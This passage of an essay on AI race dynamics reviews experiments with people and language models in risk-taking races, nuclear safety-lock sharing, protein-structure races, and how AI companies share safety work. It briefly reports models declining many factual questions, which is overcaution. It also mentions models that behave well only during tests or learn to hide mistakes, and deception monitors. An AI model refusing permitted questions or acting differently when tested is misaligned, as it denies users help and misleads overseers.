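If people do copy their rivals, a developer that persuades its rival to be careful might become more careful itself. That would strengthen the case for sharing safety methods, but only those that visibly change the rival's behavior. A method that only makes unsafe moves less dangerous wouldn't have this effect, because it would give neither player a safe move to copy.

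#### A rough test of risk compensation

The three versions also suggest how much of a safety gain people might cancel by taking more risks. If a safety method lowered the maximum risk from 60% to 10% and people were still unsafe 56% of the time, a typical winner's risk would fall from 33.5% to 5.6%. But participants in the 10% version were unsafe 64% of the time, which gives a risk of 6.4%. The extra unsafe choices would cancel about 3% of the gain, compared with roughly 30% in Gan's model.

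However, no player could move faster than 1.5 steps a round, a limit that works like the performance cap in the earlier contest between two firms. With a wider choice of speeds, people might have cancelled more of the gain. The comparison is also between different groups of people, none of whom received a new safety method during a race.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. They compared the choices of 60 players per model with those of 340 people from the original experiment. They also sorted the human players into four broad patterns, such as starting cautiously or starting aggressively and then copying the rival, and matched each model's players to the closest pattern.

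| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Share in the group's most common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 83% |

(The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was similar to the other two Gemini models.)

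The paper's subtitle refers to "extreme policies" without defining the term, but the results suggest what it means. Individual people ranged from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe at every level of risk, whereas most models kept to a narrow range. GPT-5-nano was unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time whatever the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe 33% of the time on average, but it switched abruptly from being unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% to almost none when it was 90%.

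Claude Opus 5's switch fits the payoffs better than people's behaviour did, but it also shows how a safety improvement could backfire. If a method lowered the maximum risk from 90% to 10%, a player that behaved like Claude Opus 5 would go from taking almost no risk to taking the full 10%. A typical human winner's risk would fall from about 51% to 6%.

Pham and colleagues also examined which features of the race best predicted an unsafe choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano it accounted for only 4%, and the gap between the players was a much stronger predictor.

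#### Instructions and understanding

A model's choices depended heavily on the character it was told to play. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant one raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in this game may therefore reflect its instructions more than any lasting attitude to risk.

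It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of questions about the current state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. Its choices also changed with the story used to present the game. When the story was about technology, it never made an unsafe choice at any level of risk, but with other stories and the same rules it did so up to about a third of the time. Larger models may understand the game much better, but sensible-looking moves alone are not proof that they do.

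#### More competitors

In several of the formal models, a race becomes more dangerous as competitors join. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time, regardless of the number of players.

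These results don't support the prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. In every race, a model also played against copies of itself, whereas a real race might include one unusually reckless competitor.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the falling-behind explanation. When its instructions encouraged risk, it was unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that this may be because unsafe players move faster and so are more likely to be in the lead.

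### Choices in 1,535 short scenarios

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of situations, but with only one decision in each. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios with the structure of well-known games. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Each of 15 models played both sides. Cobben and colleagues counted how often the two choices produced the highest combined payoff.

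The models achieved this in 61% of all scenarios, but in only 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas | Best joint outcome in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-5-nano | 49% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

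Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 did much worse in the stag hunts than in the other games, even though only the stag hunts can make restraint a player's best response. Perhaps these models will give up some of their own payoff for the common good but treat the other side as unlikely to do the same. If so, evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreement could affect their choices more than penalties for breaking it.

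Both studies tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-nano, and the two models' ranking reversed between them. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint outcome in 85% of the stag hunt scenarios. However, it was unsafe 72% of the time in the race with a maximum risk of 60%, where the choice between always being safe and always being unsafe is also a stag hunt. GPT-5-nano was less cooperative in the stag hunt scenarios but far safer in the race. Neither study therefore reliably measures a model's general willingness to show restraint.

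The wording of a scenario also affected the results. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made models less cooperative on average, although a few barely changed. A model advising a government could therefore recommend restraint or racing depending on whether an official describes the danger in words or supplies a table of payoffs.

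#### Agreements and mediators

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether five arrangements would help six of the models cooperate: messages between the players, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, payments between the players, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. The mediator worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games, while contracts without penalties raised it by only three points.

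Messages and contracts sometimes made outcomes worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players could exchange messages, and to 38% with contracts. Models that learned the other driver would swerve often drove straight on. The same could happen in an AI race if a developer treated its rival's promise to slow down as a chance to get ahead.

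The mediator and the contract existed only as text added to the scenario. The results show how models respond to these descriptions, but not whether rivals could set up either arrangement and trust it.

### Simulation games

Role-playing exercises can include more of the politics of a real race, such as bargaining between governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, over four years. The paper concludes that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align.

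The facilitators' experience can't show how much sharing helps, because it isn't a controlled comparison of games with and without sharing. It can suggest what might happen in a race, but it is less useful for estimating how often that would happen.

### How an experiment could test sharing

None of these studies is a controlled test of giving a safety method to a rival. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, players would have no reason to share one, because a rival's setback does not hurt them at all. Losing can even be the better result. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player is always unsafe, while the other starts safe and then copies its rival. The unsafe player always wins but can expect only about 12 points after allowing for the setback risk, compared with about 17 for the copier.

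Two changes would turn this game into a test of sharing. First, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings, and the winner's record would determine the risk. If the players tied, the computer would pick one at random and use that player's risk. Second, player A would start with a method that lowers the maximum risk from 60% to 15%, and could give player B a copy before the first round.

If both players were always unsafe, A's expected earnings would be:

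| | A keeps the method | A shares the method |
|---|---|---|
| A setback hurts only the player who suffers it | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| A setback hurts both players | 42.5 | 57.8 |

The experimenters would randomly assign pairs to face either a shared danger or a private one. Sharing safety improvements is worth 15.3 points to A when the danger is shared and nothing when it is private. If people shared improvements equally often in both cases, generosity would be a better explanation than concern about a common disaster.

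The experiment would also need a version in which the computer gives B the method automatically, and another in which B never gets it. Comparing the two versions would show whether B takes more risks after receiving the method. The comparison would be less reliable if A chose whether to share, because A might share mainly with rivals that already seemed careful.

B's response could matter more to A than the safety gain. Suppose A always took unsafe steps, and B always took safe steps without the method but unsafe ones with it. Sharing the method would lower A's expected earnings from about 103 points to 58, because A would tie a race that it would otherwise have won. A capability spillover could lower A's earnings by a similar amount. If the method also made each unsafe step slightly longer, and both players always took unsafe steps, A could expect about 100 points by keeping the method and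 58 by sharing it.

Some pairs could also begin with A several steps ahead. The payoff comparison predicts that A would share less often in these races, because B would be less likely to win and only the winner can cause a setback.

Such an experiment would need more people than the original, in which Fernández Domingos and Han had about 100 in each of the 10% and 60% versions. The difference in unsafe play between those versions was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 140 people in each version, and probably more because paired players influence each other.

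## Evidence from nuclear weapons and from scientific races

During the Cold War, the United States developed ways to stop nuclear weapons from going off by accident or without orders, and then had to decide whether to share them with its rivals. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines four such decisions. The United States shared safety methods with Moscow in two of them and withheld them from China and Pakistan in the other two.

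In some ways these cases favour sharing more than an AI race would. An accidental explosion in the Soviet Union could have started a war with the United States whichever country was ahead, so the reason to share did not depend on the rival's chance of winning, unlike in the payoff comparison. A lock on a Soviet warhead also did little to help the Soviet Union get ahead.

### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, which protects against a thief or a rogue officer. The earliest were electromechanical switches that worked like a combination lock. Engineers later built the locks into the warhead, gave them longer codes and made them disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

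An environmental sensing device protects mainly against accidents. It keeps the weapon from arming until its sensors detect the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a lorry or burns in a hangar never meets those conditions, so it stays unarmed. The device's designers need to know the weapon in detail, because the sensors have to suit its flight path and connect to its circuits without creating a new way for the circuits to fail.

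### Four decisions about sharing

| Rival | Period | Technology | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic locks | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex devices | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Shared |

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block a weapon's arming circuit, they could design one to suit their own weapons without American equipment.

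**China.** Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls that when scientific contact resumed in the 1970s, China was a latecomer to nuclear science and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn, and the United States was eager to work with it again. Weapons were more sensitive. The two countries' weapons scientists began an exchange on arms control in 1994, but the United States did not share its complex safety devices. The exchange ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

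Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 made American officials more worried about who might get hold of them. The United States helped with simpler protection, such as fences and guard training, but did not provide its advanced locks. One obstacle was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. Pakistan also suspected that an American device inside its warheads might contain a hidden way to disable them.

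In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to an exchange on the safety and security of warheads. Scientists from their weapons laboratories worked side by side under rules agreed in advance about what they could discuss. They focused on procedures and general techniques and avoided specific weapon designs. Some of the laboratories had already worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

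### Why willingness was not enough

According to Ding, willingness to share is enough for a government to pass on a simple device but not a complex one. Complex methods depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. For example, an engineer may know from experience which sensor tends to fail in the cold or which test result is a false alarm. To pass on this knowledge, engineers have to meet regularly and solve problems together. They also have to trust each other, because their conversations will come close to military secrets.

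RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson. It attributes much of the success of cooperation with the Soviet Union to earlier contact, and argues that the lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. It therefore suggests that American AI safety specialists get to know their Chinese counterparts now, even if they exchange no technical secrets, so that closer cooperation is possible later.

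The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between China and the United States on nuclear security, ten years after they opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing. Experts from the two countries still meet unofficially, and did so at the centre in July 2026.

#### Other explanations

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a device's complexity from the effect of politics. Russia is the only rival that received complex devices, and it was also the least hostile of the four at the time. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the American government paid to secure Russian weapons and nuclear material, so better relations could explain both the contact between engineers and the transfer. The failures with China and Pakistan also have political explanations, including the treaty and fear of espionage.

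The test would be stronger if the selection included a simple method that the United States refused to share, or a complex one that it shared with a hostile state, but it includes neither. The United States is also the only sharing country in the selection, so American law and domestic politics affected every decision.

We also cannot tell from these cases how much sharing reduced the danger. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep tight control of its warheads and might have developed locks without American help. No country has ever had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, but this is little evidence of the value of sharing. If the yearly chance of one were 1% without shared methods and 0.5% with them, the chance of avoiding one for 60 years would be 55% without sharing and 74% with it, so a clean record would be more likely than not either way.

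Engineers can test a nuclear weapon's lock by entering the wrong code, and a nuclear explosion is obvious when it happens. An AI developer may be unable to tell whether a safety method has made a system trustworthy or only taught it to behave well during tests. Engineers who share an AI safety method may therefore need even more contact with the rival than those who share nuclear locks, to judge whether the method works in the rival's system.

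### Objections to sharing

According to RAND, American officials feared that if Pakistan had better control over the launch of its nuclear weapons, it would keep them at higher readiness, for a net increase in risk. This is risk compensation, in which safer equipment leads to riskier behaviour. Suppose a country keeps its weapons ready to fire for 10% of the year, and a lock removes 80% of the danger of unauthorised use on each of those days. If the country then keeps its weapons ready for half the year, the total danger is the same as before the lock, and if it keeps them ready all year, the danger doubles.

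Sharing could also expose weaknesses in either side's weapons. An engineer who explains how a lock resists tampering also reveals which kinds of tampering its designers considered, and perhaps which they missed. The recipient takes a similar risk, because it must describe its warhead to get much help with a sensor inside it. The public speech about basic locks largely avoided both problems because it described the idea but not the circuit.

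#### Condemn, strike or assist

Helping a new nuclear state may also encourage others to follow it. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) uses a series of formal models to study how the United States should respond to a country that is building nuclear weapons. It starts from the point that denying countries critical materials makes those that build weapons anyway more likely to have unsafe arsenals. The United States can condemn such a country and hope that it gives up its weapons, attack it before it can complete them, or accept the weapons and help make them safe.

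In the models, the right choice depends on three conditions:

- **American preferences.** The United States may be a "purist" or a "pragmatist" about the spread of nuclear weapons. Roughly, a purist objects to any new nuclear state, while a pragmatist can accept some.
- **The other country.** Its size, its affinity with the United States and its tolerance for risk all matter.
- **Timing.** The country may not yet have a weapon, may have one that it has not deployed, may be deploying its weapons, or may have finished doing so.

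Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case, in which neither side knows exactly what type of opponent it faces and each tries to influence what the other believes. North Korea prefers an equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever its type. The United States prefers one in which North Korea never deploys its weapons, whatever its type.

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing of safety assistance matters. Suppose another country's new arsenal would reduce US security by 100 units, and an accident would reduce it by another 1,000. Assistance lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the country has already deployed its weapons, assistance lowers the expected US loss from 120 units to 110. But if it has no weapons yet, and an offer of assistance would raise the chance that it builds them from 50% to 60%, the expected loss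 rises from 60 units to 66.

Timing matters in the same way when one AI developer offers another a safety method. If the other developer has already decided to go ahead, the offer can't make it less willing to hold back.

### Which AI methods resemble the lock

An AI safety method resembles the basic lock if a rival can use it after reading a short description. Examples include a rule that no single employee can copy a model out of the company's computers, and a warning that a particular way of rewarding a model teaches it to hide its mistakes. A method is more like an environmental sensing device if engineers have to fit it to the rival's own system. A monitor that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception is probably of this kind, because its builders would need access to the model and practice in interpreting the results.

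A safety method that is easy to share may still be unsafe to share. The basic lock could not make a warhead more powerful, but RAND warns that many AI safety methods can also improve capabilities. Developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model towards any values, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. They can also use a test of a model's hacking ability to train models to hack. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer than the old ones, but they help developers with less computing power, such as Chinese companies subject to American export controls.

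The next table compares five kinds of safety work. The middle column extends the nuclear comparison to AI, and the last column draws mainly on risks identified by RAND and in the Oxford-led paper discussed below.

| Safety work | What a rival needs in order to use it | What else it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and agreed danger thresholds | A document | Little technical knowledge |
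| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A published method, then practice | A more capable model |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The test materials and people who can run them | Training material, or secrets about weapons |
| Interpretability tools | Engineers who can adapt them to its own model | Ideas for more efficient models |
| Equipment for verifying an agreement | Joint design and inspection | A hidden way into the other side's systems |

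#### Where rivals could cooperate

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of rivals working together in four areas of research. Cooperation could advance capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. Tests of whether an AI model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are especially sensitive, because their designers may draw on classified information.

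The paper concludes that two of the areas, protocols (agreed procedures) and mechanisms for verifying AI agreements, may be particularly well suited to cooperation. Protocols are more like the basic lock, since a rival can adopt a procedure without seeing anyone else's model. Verification equipment is more like the integrated device, but the two sides have a special reason to design it together, because neither will trust a mechanism that the other built alone. Researching it together would still be easier than installing it, which could require each side to let the equipment into its own data centres.

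Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later work. Their ranking therefore identifies areas where rivals would give away relatively little, but cooperation in those areas may not prevent the most harm.

RAND is more cautious and suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer. The United States and China could instead discuss risk management, danger thresholds and how to run a safety institute. The United States could also learn from these discussions. RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still debating.

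The main objection to withholding technical methods is that China's researchers will probably discover most of them anyway. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. The objection is also weaker for complex methods if Ding is right about tacit knowledge, since a rival with the basic idea may still take a long time to make it work.

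A developer that avoids technical subjects when it shares safety methods may forgo the transfers that would protect it most, because a method that gives away little may also protect little. In an even race with the earlier payoffs of 10, 2 and −50, if a shared procedure lowers the risk from B's system from 20% to 19%, A gains by sharing it only if A's chance of winning falls by less than about 1.7 percentage points as a result. In the earlier example, where the method lowered B's risk to 5%, A gained by sharing it however much its chance of winning fell.

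### Haste in determining protein structures

The nuclear cases concern sharing and do not measure whether competition makes developers less careful. A scientific race offers better data on this question. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first.

To determine a structure, a team usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more careful modelling improve the structure but take time. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores every structure on measures that the team cannot manipulate, such as the level of detail in the X-ray data and how well the model fits data set aside for checking. Hill and Stein combine three of these measures into a quality index.

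In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project without knowing how far a rival has got. Working longer improves the result but raises the chance of coming second. The model predicts that the most valuable projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them worst.

#### How the study separates haste from difficulty

Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they instead predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Their sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein.

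The high-value proteins were over 60% more likely to have two teams racing and both close to finishing. Scientists also completed these proteins faster and with worse results. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth, so the greater difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of it. The gap also appeared when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so it cannot be fully explained by careless scientists choosing important proteins.

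As a further check, they looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to determine a wide variety of protein structures for others to use. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. If the structures of important proteins were simply harder to determine, quality should have fallen just as steeply with importance among these groups.

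| Comparison | Time from X-ray data to submission | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-value against low-value proteins, ordinary teams | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same gap, after subtracting the gap among the public groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein prefer the second row and consider it conservative, because the public groups may have cared somewhat about competition too. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations would move an average structure to about the 34th percentile. The time figures are less certain, because the archive does not record how long a team spent growing its crystals.

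They also ran a survey experiment in several fields of science, which randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project appeared. Researchers who thought their project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. These are stated intentions, but random assignment means that differences between projects can't explain the result.

#### A mild penalty for losing

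Scientists who come second in these races still get much of the reward. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), finds that teams beaten to publication receive 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals. Yet the fear of losing apparently still makes scientists rush. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists spend even less time on a project when the difference in reward between first and second place is larger. Many people expect that difference to be much larger in a race for advanced AI.

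Haste was also expensive. About 35% of the structures from ordinary teams in the sample had X-ray data too coarse to meet a suggested standard for designing drugs. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment, which cost more than it would have for the first team to slow down. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since the archive opened in 1971.

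This is good evidence that competition reduces care, but a poor protein structure does not endanger the rival laboratory. Scientists in these races therefore had no reason to improve a competitor's work, or to slow down out of fear for themselves, as AI developers might. The data also end in 2018, and conditions have changed since then. In July 2021, the AI system AlphaFold gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures without new experiments, and *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines what happened afterwards.

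The public groups also shared their results sooner, submitting structures over a year earlier on average than other scientists, probably in part because they seldom wrote a paper first. Their proteins were somewhat smaller and simpler, which may also have saved time. For the least valuable proteins, their structures were about as good as other scientists', and a clear gap in quality appeared only where competition was strongest.

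## How AI developers share safety work in practice

Part of Anthropic's case for building advanced AI is that it can improve safety at rival companies. Its chief executive describes this plan, which he calls the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In this plan, a careful company publishes its safety methods, and other companies adopt them. Its good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match those practices, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

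The argument for sharing depends on rivals adopting published methods. The record can show whether they did, but it provides much less evidence about why, or about whether anyone became safer.

### The race to the top

In the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky described three ways a competitive AI company could reduce risk. It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for rivals to adopt. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to be responsible too, perhaps with measures of their own. And it can tell the world how its models behave, whatever its rivals do. Karnofsky acknowledged that he is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

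The plan to make safety measures easy to adopt fits his view that many AI companies want to go fast and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. These companies won't hold back in exchange for rivals holding back, but they may still adopt a safety measure that requires almost nothing of them.

Karnofsky's model is a campaign for cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he used to run, funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food companies to buy eggs only from cage-free farms. Many companies pledged to do so, and he guessed that they had kept at least about half of their pledges. He thinks this approach works only when the measure is cheap. But protesters pressured the companies in that campaign, and an inspector can see whether a hen is in a cage. It is harder to check that a company has adopted an AI safety method and uses it properly.

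Amodei gives an example of pressure that comes from hiring rather than protest. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim.

He also admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company influences others most when it is in the lead, but being ahead also accelerates the field. If Anthropic's methods cut the risk from every rival's system by a quarter while the extra competition raised that risk by a third, the two effects would cancel exactly. Nobody has measured either effect.

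### Who published safety frameworks, and when

Anthropic's main evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
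|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025 | 17 |

Thirteen organisations, including xAI, Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab, had published a framework by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation GovAI.

In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow "within a few months". That timing fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. Meta took 17 months, almost as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's model, so a safety method that spread that slowly might arrive too late to matter.

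A summit deadline explains the timing of the later frameworks better than competition with Anthropic does. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. All three published theirs that month. The existing frameworks may still have given governments the idea of asking for more.

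Anthropic also says that the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the company's later changes, gives it similar credit for the state laws. If they are right, legislation may have mattered more than imitation, because laws also apply to companies that would never have copied Anthropic.

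### One method, from publication to use by rivals

Two companies with similar frameworks, or plans for managing risk, may have very different safeguards, so technical methods are a better test of whether safety work spreads between companies. Anthropic says that some companies have built classifiers like the ones it introduced in May 2025, which screen a model's inputs and outputs to block help with biological weapons. But it does not name those companies or say whether they used its work.

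Developers have documented the spread of an older method, Constitutional AI, in their own papers. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a written list of principles, then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements guide further training. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the answers instead.

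| Date | Developer | Use of the method |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Anthropic | Introduced it as a way to make an assistant less harmful with fewer human judgements |
| December 2023 | Google | Made training data for its first Gemini models with a procedure loosely inspired by it, using Google's content policies as the principles |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek | Used it to train DeepSeek-V3, with the model's own votes as feedback |

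Google and China's DeepSeek both cited Anthropic's paper, so the source of the idea is clear. Constitutional AI appeared in Google's report a year after the paper and in DeepSeek's after two years, though either company may have started using it earlier. Neither needed Anthropic's help, just as Soviet engineers could copy the basic nuclear lock from a description.

These papers support the claim that a safety method is easy to copy, but they are weaker evidence that copying protects the inventor. DeepSeek credited the method with much better results in subjective evaluations of its model's answers, which suggests that the method also made the model more capable. None of the three papers measured the chance of a catastrophe. Google and DeepSeek might also have developed something similar if Anthropic had kept the method secret.

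### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies publish a lot of safety research but also withhold some. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from people who have worked at three of them. Calvin French-Owen, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical problems such as hate speech and attempts to misuse the models. But Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

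The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind embargoed "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. An Anthropic researcher said that staff were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These accounts show that companies withhold some work, but not how much or how important it is.

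Many of the reasons for not publishing safety work are harmless. Researchers are busy, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Publishing a successful attack on a released model could help criminals. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn to misbehave by training on published descriptions of AI misbehaviour.

Other reasons are commercial. A more reliable model is a better product, and a company that expects stricter laws may want to be the only one ready for them. The post cites Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Some also feared that shared data would reveal how their systems worked.

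Secrecy may delay the spread of breakthroughs more than it prevents it. A former OpenAI employee told the post's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which could help companies near one another. A lab in another country would probably hear about them later.

### Sharing through a forum and through joint tests

AI companies also share information privately, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they set up in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability, including models' ability to act autonomously.

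According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of this agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for dealing with those dangers. Members therefore seem to use the forum to share warnings more than safety methods. As in Ding's model, a warning could also lead a rival to speed up. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works, so outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented any harm.

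In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models in most tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

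The exercise gave each company an outside view of its faults and some evidence about its rival's safeguards. It covered only models the companies had already released. A joint test before release would do more to prevent a disaster, but it would also reveal more about each company's progress.

### What antitrust law allows

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the joint tests left out unreleased models. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company may avoid cooperating even if it would probably win in court, because an investigation is costly and embarrassing.

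US antitrust law is more lenient toward companies that share research than toward companies that agree to slow down. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research, and a company that loses a case may have to pay only the actual damages instead of triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, and an agreement to pause AI development could easily count as one.

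In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might be lawful, because a company can make that choice alone. Assisting the other project would probably require its consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

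In December 2024, American regulators withdrew guidelines that had described which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Felstead suggests new guidelines that protect safety research, an antitrust exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks, and an amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act that would permit joint pauses in response to specific dangers. Companies can already ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance.

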